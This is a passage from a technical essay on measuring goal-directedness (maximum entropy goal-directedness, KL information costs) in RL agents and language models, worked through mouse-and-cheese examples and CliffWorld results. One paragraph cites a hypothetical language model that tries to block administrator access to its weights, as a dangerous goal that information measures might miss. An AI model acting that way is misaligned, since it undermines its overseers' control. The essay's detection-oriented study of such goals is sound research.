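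Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty, and those who keep it often make it very small. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used a weight of 0.001. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same weight on tasks with checkable answers and no penalty in its main results on other tasks. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the weight to zero, following other recent work. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes the penalty to reduce drift and stabilize training on limited data. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (November 2026) still gives the KL-regularized objective as the standard one.

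If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a KL weight of 0.001 applies to the summed KL, raising the success rate from 1% to 100% incurs a penalty of 0.0046. A penalty this small has almost no effect on how often the ideal policy passes. It can still determine which correct responses the policy favors, because they all earn the same reward.

Two studies favour keeping a penalty. Shah and colleagues trained models on responses from versions that were several updates old, a common way to speed up large runs. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, corrected the gradient for such older responses, and their method scored up to six percentage points higher than DAPO on competition maths. They also changed how the method limits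 large updates and periodically renewed the reference, so the penalty may not account for all of the gain.

A recent reference can work better than an old one. When Huang and colleagues used the original base model as the reference instead of the peak model, performance deteriorated rapidly. But as with trust-region methods, a penalty against a recent reference covers only the change since that reference. To measure the total KL divergence from reinforcement learning, one must compare the final model with the model before that training, using responses from the final model. The same comparison works for a model trained without a penalty.

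## How much of a policy's information cost is due to its goal?

The KL divergence between a trained policy and its reference, measured in nats, includes both the changes the goal required and every other change. To separate the two, we need a model of how an agent would behave if it had the goal and no unrelated habits.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing whether something has goals by trying to predict it as if it did. For the mouse, we assume that it wants the cheese, believes what it sees and acts sensibly, and then check whether it behaves as predicted. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarizes his position, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but how well the stance predicts its behaviour for a given observer is objective. Because the stance can predict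 behaviour more or less well, a goal can be more or less real.

MacDermott and colleagues quantify this idea as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To score predictions, they need a probability for every action, and "it wants the cheese" doesn't provide one because it doesn't specify how often the mouse makes mistakes. So for each level of return an agent could reach, they take the policy with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing about the agent beyond its return.

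In a Markov decision process, exactly one policy has the highest entropy at each return, and it is the soft-optimal policy π_β for some β, with uniform choice as the reference. The family also includes negative values of β, which describe agents that avoid the reward. MEG is the score of the member of this family that best predicts the agent:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ log( π_β(a|s) / (1/N) ) ]

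Here N is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor has β = log 2. It gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The difference is the 0.193 nats found earlier.

MEG borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the most popular version models the demonstrator as maximizing return plus an entropy bonus, which lets it treat imperfect actions as random mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that best explains the behaviour, whereas MEG measures how well a given reward explains it.

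#### Scale, bounds and influence

Multiplying every reward by 2 or adding a constant doesn't change an agent's goal, so it shouldn't change the agent's score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it doesn't change MEG. Doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same policy, so the original and doubled rewards generate the same family of predictors.

A measure that fixed β at 1 would fail this test. For a mouse that never misses, doubling the reward would raise the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem to want the cheese more. For the 80% mouse, doubling the reward would lower the score from 0.166 nats to −0.125, because the predictor would be too confident.

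MEG also stays the same when every reward changes sign. A mouse that finds the cheese only 20% of the time scores 0.193 nats, the same as the 80% mouse. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the agent's performance is to be accidental. They add that anyone who wants a negative score for such a mouse can multiply MEG by the sign of its return relative to chance.

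The score can't fall below zero, because the family of predictors includes uniform choice. It also can't exceed the sum of log N over the agent's decisions, where N is the number of actions available at each decision, so longer tasks and larger sets of actions allow higher scores. The score reaches this maximum when the agent follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as an amount of evidence, and a short task can provide only a little.

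If the agent's actions can't affect the reward, every policy has the same return. The policy with the highest entropy is then uniform choice, and MEG is zero. For example, a mouse can't affect the weather, so its MEG with respect to sunshine is zero, even if the days on which it runs are sunny.

### Computing MEG

If the reward is known, the algorithm only has to find β. The slope of the score with respect to β is the agent's return minus the return of the predictor π_β, so the algorithm raises β when this difference is positive and lowers β when it is negative. The score is concave in β, so any local maximum the search finds is also the global maximum.

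The 80% mouse has a return of 0.6. Starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, the search moves β to 0.6, then 0.663, then 0.683, and converges to log 2 ≈ 0.693, where the predictor's return is also 0.6. At every step, the algorithm must solve the soft Bellman equation again and find the return of the new π_β. It therefore needs to run policies in the environment, and recordings of the agent alone aren't enough.

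#### When nobody has stated the goal

Sometimes an observer has only a rough idea of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases they define MEG as the highest score that any reward function in a chosen class achieves.

The observer can choose the class by naming a target, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and allowing every reward that depends only on that target. Scale and added constants don't matter, so only three such rewards are distinct: one that is higher for getting the cheese, one that is higher for missing it and one that is the same for both. The 80% mouse scores 0.193, 0.193 and 0 on them, so its MEG for this target is 0.193 nats.

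For larger problems, the algorithm represents the reward with a neural network and adjusts the network and β together. It changes the reward to favour outcomes that the agent reaches more often than the current predictor does. This search may not find the best reward, so its result is a lower bound.

Suppose the mouse's movements affect its health next week only through whether it gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, under their definition, the mouse is then at least as goal-directed towards the cheese as towards its health. They prove this by replacing any reward for health with the average health reward that follows from each cheese outcome. Every policy's return stays the same, so the predictors do too. An observer can therefore look for evidence of a distant goal in the nearer outcomes through which the agent must pursue it.

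### From MEG to the information cost

A short derivation from the definition connects MEG to the information penalty. Let the reference π0 be uniform choice, and take any policy π and any β. Inserting π_β into the log-ratio of π to π0 splits the policy's information cost into two sums:

information cost of π = E_π[ Σ log(π_β/π0) ] + E_π[ Σ log(π/π_β) ]

The sum containing π_β/π0 is the score that MEG maximizes. The other is the KL divergence of π from π_β over the whole episode. Their total doesn't depend on β, so the β that makes the score largest also makes the divergence smallest:

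MEG(π) = information cost of π − min over β of KL(π‖π_β)

MEG is the goal part of the information cost, and the smallest divergence is the residual. Neither can be negative.

The score has a simpler form. By the soft Bellman equation, for an episode without discounting,

log[π_β(a|s)/π0(a|s)] = β[Q_β(s,a) − V_β(s)], with Q_β(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V_β(s')]

On average, then, each step adds β times the reward, plus the soft value of the next state, minus the soft value of the current one. When we add up the steps of an episode, every soft value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the soft value at the end of the episode is zero. Everything cancels except the rewards and the starting value:

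E_π[ Σ log(π_β/π0) ] = βJ(π) − βV_β

The policy π now appears only through its return, J(π). If π does at least as well as the reference, the maximum over β is C(J(π)), the height of the value-information curve at that return. If π does worse, the maximizing β is negative, and the goal part is the least information needed for a return that low. The curve is convex and zero at the reference's return, so the goal part never decreases as π's return moves further from the reference's in either direction.

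O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, proves that at a given β, the KL divergence of any policy from π_β (the residual) equals β times the shortfall in that policy's penalized return. This is the multi-step version of the identity that gave the one-step solution.

### A mouse that squeaks

Suppose the mouse also squeaks or stays silent each time it moves. Squeaking has no effect on the cheese. The reference policy picks the direction and the squeak with separate coin flips, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time and always squeaks.

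The policy's information cost is log 4 − 0.500 = 0.886 nats. An agent that wants only the cheese has no reason to favour squeaking, so every soft-optimal policy for the cheese squeaks half the time. The best predictor again has β = log 2. It predicts the direction 0.193 nats better than chance, but does no better than chance on the squeak. The goal part of the cost is therefore 0.193 nats, and the residual is the other 0.693 nats.

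O'Donoghue's identity gives the same residual. At β = log 2, the penalty is 1.443 per nat, so the mouse's penalized return is 0.6 − 1.443 × 0.886 = −0.678. The best attainable penalized return is 0.322, so the shortfall is 1. Multiplying it by β gives 0.693 nats.

The next table compares this mouse with four others. Information costs are in nats, and a mouse that squeaks "at random" squeaks half the time.

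| Behaviour | Return | Information cost | Goal part | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cheese 80% of the time, squeaks at random | 0.6 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Finds the cheese 80% of the time, always squeaks | 0.6 | 0.886 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| Never misses on the left, 60% on the right, squeaks at random | 0.6 | 0.357 | 0.193 | 0.164 |
| Always turns left, squeaks at random | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
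| Never misses, always squeaks | 1 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The mouse that always turns left has as high an information cost as a mouse that never misses, but none of that cost is due to a goal.

The mouse that never misses on the left has no habit unrelated to the cheese, but it still has a residual. It succeeds 80% of the time on average, and a mouse that erred equally often on both sides could match that with 0.193 nats. The residual therefore also includes information that the agent used inefficiently in pursuing the goal.

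How much of a policy's information cost is due to its goal depends on which goal the observer names. If the observer names a goal that rewards both cheese and squeaking, the share of the squeaking mouse's 0.886 nats due to that goal approaches 100% as the reward for squeaking grows.

#### An inefficient walker

The same split works over many steps. In the three-state chain, suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts in state 2, next to the goal. It moves to the goal with probability 3/4 and otherwise falls back to state 1, from which it always returns to state 2. The agent reaches the goal in 1.67 steps on average, and its policy has an information cost of 0.405 nats.

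The soft-optimal policy that also takes 1.67 steps has β = 0.322 and an information cost of 0.248 nats, so the residual is 0.158 nats (after rounding). We can also find the residual by comparing the two policies state by state. From state 2, the soft-optimal policy moves to the goal with probability 0.794 and the agent does so with probability 0.75, which adds only 0.007 nats over the episode. From state 1, the soft-optimal policy moves towards the goal with probability 0.638, whereas the agent always does, which adds the remaining 0.150 nats.

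The agent makes no mistakes in state 1, which it seldom visits, but does make them next to the goal. Most of the residual comes from behaviour that looks like determined pursuit of the goal.

### What the penalty adds when the goal is known

An observer who knows the reward, the environment and the reference policy can calculate the goal part, in nats, from the return alone, so it adds no information beyond the return. The first three mice in the table behave very differently, but their returns are equal and so are their goal parts.

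Restating a return in nats has some use, because a return of 0.6 means little unless the reader knows the task, while 0.193 nats is how far an agent must depart from the reference to do that well. Nats also allow comparisons between tasks with different units of reward. But two policies with the same return on the same task always get the same value in nats, and measuring their information costs can't show that one pursues the goal more than the other.

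The new information in a policy's penalty is the residual. It shows how much of the policy's departure from the reference its return doesn't require. It doesn't show what the rest is for. A useless habit, a second goal and badly distributed effort can all produce the same number of nats. (The ways in which both parts can mislead deserve separate treatment.)

### Other references and discounted rewards

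MEG compares policies with uniform choice, but the derivation used only the form of π_β, so it also holds for any other fixed reference that gives every action some probability. The split can therefore be applied to language models, for which uniform choice among tokens would be a poor reference.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the least information costs in the earlier table for language-model training are goal parts. If a trained model always gives the same correct response, any information cost above that minimum is residual, because the reward doesn't distinguish among correct responses.

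A reference that changes with the policy breaks the argument, because the value-information curve then changes too.

#### Discounting

When rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the soft values cancel only if the information cost is discounted at the same rate. The equation for Q_β then contains γV_β(s') instead of V_β(s'), and weighting later steps by γ, γ² and so on makes each soft value cancel with the matching one in the next step. If only the rewards are discounted, a fraction 1 − γ of every later soft value remains.

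Gleave and Toyer carry out this cancellation while showing that inverse reinforcement learning amounts to fitting a reward by maximum likelihood. They find that the expected discounted sum of the actions' log-probabilities equals the return minus the starting soft value, apart from a constant that comes from the dynamics. They stress that the cancellation requires averaging over the environment's true dynamics. In a small set of recorded episodes, the next states won't occur with exactly the right frequencies, so the result is only approximate.

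*Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) derives the relation for an arbitrary reference policy and random dynamics, and uses it for training. The optimal policy and its soft values must satisfy the relation along any sequence of actions, so the method trains two networks to reduce the error in it. Because the relation holds regardless of which policy chose the actions, the agent can also learn from old experience. As in other trust-region methods, the reference policy changes as the agent learns.

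#### Optimal policies

For a policy with the highest possible return, the prediction score keeps rising as β grows, so no finite β is best. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that π_β in this limit approaches the optimal policy with the smallest discounted information cost relative to the reference. The goal part of every optimal policy's information cost is therefore the cost of this limiting policy.

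Suppose an agent can leave a room by four doors, two of which lead to equally good outcomes. An agent that always uses the same good door has an information cost of log 4 = 1.386 nats. The closest optimal policy uses both good doors equally often and has a cost of 0.693 nats, so half of the agent's cost is residual. Müller and Cayci prove a version of Pythagoras's theorem for information costs, which guarantees that, for any optimal policy, the total cost is the closest optimal policy's cost plus the residual.

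They also show that the lost return shrinks exponentially as β rises, so a moderate β often comes close enough in practice. For the mouse that never misses, the score at β = 3 is within 0.003 nats of its limit of 0.693. The rate depends on the task and is slow when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best.

### Measurements in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and at each step the wind has a 0.3 probability of pushing the agent one extra square upwards. The goal square gives a reward of +10, cliff squares give −10, and all other squares give −1.

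In one experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but made a random move with probability ε. The researchers measured MEG, in nats, for the environment's own reward and for a class of rewards that a small neural network could compute from the agent's state alone.

| Chance of a random move, ε | Known reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
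| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the agent becomes more random, as MacDermott and colleagues expected. More surprisingly, at ε = 0.1, the learned reward predicts the agent's behaviour 23.7 nats better than the reward the policy was designed for.

No reward can have a goal part larger than the policy's whole information cost, so that cost is at least about 26.1 nats. The goal part for the environment's reward is only 2.4 nats, which leaves a residual of at least 23.7. The residual is probably this large because the agent makes random moves as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A soft-optimal policy would act less randomly near the cliff than elsewhere, and could reach the same return with far less information. As with the walker in the chain, a large residual needn't mean that the agent has another goal.

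The learned reward could also mislead an observer. It predicts the policy much better than the reward that produced the policy does, because it can favour whichever squares the agent tends to visit.

In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal region from one square to as many as four along the top row and the last column, and the agent followed optimal policies for each size.

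| Length of goal region | Known reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They conclude that goal-directedness towards the known reward decreases as the task gets easier, since more policies do well by accident. The scores mostly fall, but the last one rises from 16.8 to 18.9. The definition allows this, because enlarging the goal region can also raise the best attainable return, and the goal part of an optimal policy's information cost is the information needed to reach that return.

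The scores for the learned reward stay high throughout. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when the region is large, so a reward for those squares alone predicts the policy better than a reward for the whole region. With a region of length 4, at least 16.5 nats of the policy's information cost are residual for the broad goal, even though the policy is optimal for that goal.

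With a single goal square, the learned reward scores 34.3 nats and the true reward scores 37.8. If the network could represent the true reward, a perfect search would have reached at least 37.8, so the search fell at least 3.5 nats short. The learned scores are averages over several runs, and the score for a single goal square varied the most from run to run.

If the two experiments used the same settings, making one move in ten random reduced the goal part of the optimal policy's information cost from 37.8 nats to 2.4. The value-information curve is steepest near the best return, so a few mistakes can remove most of the goal part even though the agent still heads for the goal on nearly every move.

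## When do the information measures misjudge goal-directedness?

A policy's information cost, its mutual information and its goal part can differ widely. As an example, four mice each turn left or right and either squeak or stay silent. The reference policy makes both choices by coin flip. A light is on half the time, regardless of which side the cheese is on. The state consists of the cheese's side and the light, and all values are in nats.

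| Mouse | Information cost | Mutual information | Goal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cheese 80% of the time, squeaks at random | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Finds the cheese 80% of the time, always squeaks | 0.886 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Finds the cheese 80% of the time, squeaks exactly when the light is on | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.193 |
| Cheese is always on the left, always goes left, squeaks at random | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

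Always squeaking adds 0.693 nats to the information cost but nothing to the mutual information, because the squeak is the same in every state. Squeaking at the light does depend on the state, so it adds 0.693 nats to both, even though it brings the mouse no cheese. Mutual information can therefore rise when an agent responds closely to its surroundings without pursuing anything in them.

Mutual information has the opposite fault when the cheese never moves. The mouse that always goes left gets all the cheese, but its mutual information is zero because its moves don't vary with the state.

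The goal part is reasonable for all four mice, but the last case shows that a habit can look like the pursuit of a goal. A mouse that always turns left has a goal part of zero when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, but 0.693 nats when the cheese is always on the left. An observer has to move the cheese to find out whether the mouse is pursuing it or turning left out of habit.

### References that already pursue the goal

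Suppose the reference policy is the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time and squeaks at random. Measured against itself, this mouse has an information cost of zero and a goal part of zero, though it pursues the cheese exactly as before.

If the reference policy gets the cheese 80% of the time, a mouse that improves to 90% has a goal part of only 0.037 nats, compared with 0.368 if the reference is a coin flip. Under the same 80% reference, a mouse that loses interest and moves at random has a goal part of 0.223 nats, six times as much. Its return is lower than the reference's, so the best predictor has a negative β and models the mouse as avoiding cheese, although the mouse is indifferent to it.

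Language models have the same problem. Training on worked examples can lower the minimum KL divergence needed for success from 4.61 to 0.69 nats, even when the final model is the same. If the reference policy is updated during training, it can also take on the goal-directed behavior, which lowers the measured divergence. A preset entropy target can determine the average divergence before training starts.

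MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by always using uniform choice as the reference. But for a language model with 100,000 possible tokens, uniform choice produces gibberish, and each token the model is certain of adds 11.5 nats to the KL divergence from that reference. Most of the divergence would then come from writing readable text.

### Actions, rounds and easy goals

Uniform choice depends on how the observer lists the actions. Suppose the observer distinguishes three speeds for right turns but only one for left turns. Choosing uniformly among these four actions means going right 75% of the time. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the goal part rises from 0.693 to 1.386 nats if the cheese is always on the left, and falls to 0.288 nats if it is always on the right.

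Distinguishing three speeds in each direction would not change the goal part. It could only increase the residual, by at most log 3 = 1.099 nats, which happens when the mouse always moves at the same speed.

Scores also add up over rounds. Over four rounds, the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has a goal part of 0.771 nats, more than a mouse that always finds it has in one round. Dividing by the number of decisions corrects this but makes the score too low when few decisions matter. If a mouse makes ten choices that don't matter and then one turn that decides whether it finds the cheese, choosing that turn perfectly gives it only 0.063 nats per decision.

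Easy goals produce low scores however reliably the agent achieves them. Suppose a mouse chooses among ten doors and always picks one with cheese behind it. Its goal part is log 10 = 2.303 nats if one door has cheese and log(10/9) = 0.105 nats if nine do. A mouse that finds the cheese half the time when only one door has it has a goal part of 0.511 nats, about five times that of the mouse that always succeeds when nine doors have cheese.

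A policy that minimizes a reward can score as high on an information measure as one that maximizes it. This could mislead someone checking for a dangerous goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a language model that tries to block administrator access to its weights. Against a coin-flip reference, a model that always allows access and one that always blocks it both have a goal part of 0.693 nats for blocking it. MacDermott and colleagues' sign correction would separate the two.

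### Similar policies in different places

MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different states. Suppose a mouse first chooses between two rooms. In one, it plays ten rounds of finding the cheese, with a reward of +1 or −1 each round. In the other, nothing it does has any effect.

Two mice have policies that differ in a single state, where one always enters the cheese room and the other always enters the empty room. Both would find the cheese in every round if they were in the cheese room. Measured against a coin-flip policy, the goal part is 7.62 nats for the first mouse and zero for the second.

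Some of this gap is justified, because a mouse that wanted cheese would have chosen the cheese room. But we can't predict from the zero what the other mouse would do if someone moved it to that room.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring agents after deliberate changes to their environment could separate true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should still predict behaviour after the change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an observer can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent's behaviour.

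### A reward for every policy

The scores so far are for a goal the observer names in advance. An observer who can choose any reward after seeing the policy can always pick one that leaves no residual. At β = 1, any policy π is soft-optimal for the log-ratio reward introduced earlier, r(s,a) = log[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)], so its goal part equals its whole information cost.

For the mouse that squeaks at the light, this reward is 1.163 for a correct turn and −0.223 for a wrong one, as long as the mouse squeaks when the light is on and stays silent when it is off. Otherwise, the reward is minus infinity. The mouse's average reward is 0.886, which equals its whole information cost, so the squeaks now count as part of its goal. A reward like this exists for every policy with a finite information cost. If goals are unrestricted, the goal part therefore always equals the whole information cost, and measuring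 it separately adds no information.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a given policy when the agent receives an entropy bonus. Choose any number v(s) for each state. If the policy gives every action some probability, it is soft-optimal for the reward

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

and v is its soft value. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 40 numbers, but a policy supplies only 30 independent ones, so 10 remain free.

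In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to pick one of these rewards. They stress that the rule selects a representative of the set and doesn't remove the ambiguity. The result also applies to language models. In *Direct Value Optimization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) use the fact that any language model is an optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

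A simpler example is a reward of zero, which fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal, a classical result cited in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025). Unlike the log-ratio reward, a zero reward doesn't affect MEG, because its soft-optimal policy is random choice, which predicts no better than chance.

#### Restricting the target variables

MacDermott and colleagues respond by letting the reward depend only on chosen target variables, which exclude the agent's own actions. A result by Cao and colleagues shows why this can work. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy can be soft-optimal only if a single set of state values explains the relative odds of all actions in every state, and most policies don't meet this condition.

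Squeaking and staying silent lead to the same next state, so a soft-optimal mouse would do each equally often. A mouse that always squeaks is therefore not soft-optimal for any reward on states. But if the state includes a sound meter's reading, a reward for loud readings can explain the habit.

For a language model, a state is the text so far, and each possible token leads to a different text. Any model that gives every token some probability therefore fits some reward on states, so requiring the reward to depend only on states rules out none of these models. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output would not be very insightful. A target outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoids this problem.

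The set of targets can also be too narrow. Suppose a mouse is told each round to either fetch the cheese or avoid it, with equal probability, and always obeys. It gets the cheese half the time, so its goal part for cheese is zero. If the reward can also depend on the instruction, the goal part is 0.693 nats. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction among the targets when an agent follows instructions.

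An observer could instead penalize complex rewards, but would have to choose a measure of complexity. More observations can also narrow the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two sufficiently different environments or discount factors either determines the reward up to a constant or shows that no single reward fits both. The result assumes that the agent is exactly soft-optimal in both cases and that the observer knows τ.

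### Can goal-directedness be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples involve outcomes that the agent can't change. They argue that random wandering in a room without cheese is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, so the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG is zero for every policy in that room. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The scores are indeed equal, but a score of zero means that assuming a desire for cheese predicts the agent's behaviour no better than chance.

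In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. MEG is zero whenever every policy has the same return, so it is zero here however the observer draws the causal diagram. This contradicts Rajcic and Søgaard's suggestion that the result depends on what counts as affecting the outcome.

These examples reveal a real weakness in the score, which doesn't separate wanting something from being able to get it. A mouse that searches an empty room for cheese has a goal part of zero. So does a slow mouse that runs to the cheese every time but always loses it to a faster rival. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a proposal to estimate an agent's capabilities first, then compare its behaviour with the best an agent with those capabilities could do.

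#### Cheese or something yellow?

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this particular piece, any food, or anything yellow. They even ask whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy the mouse.

If the cheese is the only yellow object in the room, rewards for cheese and for yellow objects give every policy the same return and therefore the same goal part. An observer can separate the two goals by putting cheese on one side and a yellow block on the other. A mouse that always goes to the cheese then has a goal part of 0.693 nats for cheese and zero for yellow objects. The observer can separate any two goals this way if some test gives them different returns, but no finite set of tests can separate all possible goals. The objection therefore succeeds against any claim to have found the agent's one true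 goal, but it is weaker against a score for a goal that the observer has stated.

#### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that decide at the same time, where each mouse's decision depends on the other's. The causal diagram for this case contains a loop, which MEG's definition doesn't allow. Methods from game theory can handle this case, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

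If one mouse follows a fixed policy, it is part of the other's environment, and the observer can calculate MEG as before. The objection is stronger if the rival adapts. To find the goal part, the observer has to run soft-optimal policies in the agent's place, and an adaptive rival would respond differently to each one, so the policies would not face the same environment.

#### A score for a mouse in a room

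More generally, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score reflects only the fit between a system and the model an observer uses to describe it. This is largely right, but two observers who agree on the goal, actions, reference and environment will calculate the same score from the same behaviour. The score is objective in that sense, although it isn't a property of the mouse alone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

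One proposed alternative is to watch agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without attributing goals to the agents. But to recognize persistence, an observer still has to decide which outcome the agent is persisting towards.

### Rocks, thermostats and random numbers

Abel and colleagues argue that judgements about agency always depend on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes. Under the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs. They argue that an observer must make a further choice before judging any of these properties. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

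One of their examples shows that the information cost can depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. A program's random-number generator could belong to either. Suppose the 80% mouse turns the wrong way whenever a random number falls in the lowest fifth of its range. If the generator is part of the mouse, the mouse's turns have an information cost of 0.193 nats. If the generator is part of the environment, the number is part of the state, which then determines each turn, so the information cost and the mutual information both rise to 0.693 nats. The goal part stays at 0.193 nats because the return is the same and the number doesn't help the mouse find cheese. Other choices of boundary may still change the goal part.

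To identify the source of actions, Abel and colleagues rely on an earlier algorithm by Zachary Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in causal diagrams. MacDermott and colleagues show that this algorithm can find an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another of essentially the same system, because someone has to label certain variables as mechanisms. MEG doesn't need these labels, and its value is the same for both diagrams.

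A rock rolling downhill is a harder case for these measures. Suppose an observer treats ten forks in its path as decisions between left and right, and only one sequence of turns leads to the bottom. If the reference policy chooses each turn by coin flip, a rock that always takes that path has a goal part of 6.93 nats, the maximum. MEG's definition allows this because the observer chooses which variables count as decisions. If the reference is instead the rock's passive dynamics, as in Todorov's control problems, the rock's KL divergence from the reference is zero.

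A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° is like the mouse whose cheese never moves. It may score highly for keeping the room at 20°, but an observer can discover the fault by turning the dial to 25° and seeing that the room stays at 20°.

These judgements depend on the frame, as Abel and colleagues argue, but some frames can still be better than others. They themselves suggest choosing a frame by how well it predicts or explains a system. Gravity does better on that test than a desire to reach the bottom, because it also predicts that the rock will come to rest in a hollow halfway down.

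### What the score is evidence for

MacDermott and colleagues also respond to such problems by interpreting MEG as a measure of how much evidence a set of variables provides about an agent's goal-directedness. A low score may then mean only that the observer chose the wrong variables.

On this reading, each round with the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time gives an average of 0.193 nats of evidence that it is pursuing cheese rather than flipping a coin. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 16 rounds, or 5 if the mouse never misses. So it makes sense that longer tests give higher scores and easy goals give lower ones.

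But this is evidence only against random choice. If the cheese is always on the left, the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese and the hypothesis that it always turns left predict every move equally well. Each additional round adds 0.693 nats of evidence against random choice but doesn't help distinguish these two hypotheses. A more useful test would compare the best explanation that involves a goal with the best one that doesn't.

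Under the evidential reading, a high score means that the observer can detect the goal in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent would give up much to achieve it.

### Looking inside the agent

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying an agent's internal mechanisms might reveal which variables its goals concern, in a way that remains valid when the environment changes, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

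Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this would settle the matter. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse might learn to search for cheese while representing only something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. These classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

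I think that conclusion is too strong. A network's weights determine its behaviour, so if the tasks require different answers, running the network on a few examples would reveal which task it had learned. The experiment shows that these classifiers couldn't identify the task, but they may have been poorly suited to the problem, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues had more success with activations, the values that a network computes as it runs, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate grids written as text, then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct each grid from the model's activations. The probe labelled the goal's cell correctly in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal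 too.

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Such moves lower any score based on return, even if the model is pursuing the goal with an imprecise idea of where it is. The figure may overstate how often this happens, because an open grid often has two optimal moves out of four, so a mistaken move can be optimal on an inaccurate reconstruction by chance. In mazes with only one route between any two points, the figure was 37.4%.

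Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. They replaced some of the model's activations with those from grids in which the goal or the agent had moved. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had read them, didn't change the model's moves. Replacing them in all layers changed the moves, but only when done at the tokens describing the grid or just before the model's answer. A probe can therefore find the goal's location in a model's activations without showing that the model uses that information to choose its moves.

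## What do measurements on trained agents show?

MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG in CliffWorld, a grid small enough to calculate soft-optimal policies directly. Studies of language models have mostly measured other things, such as how much of its ability a model uses or how far its moves are from optimal. Some of these quantities are measured in bits, so they are easy to confuse with the information penalty.

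### How much of its ability does a model use?

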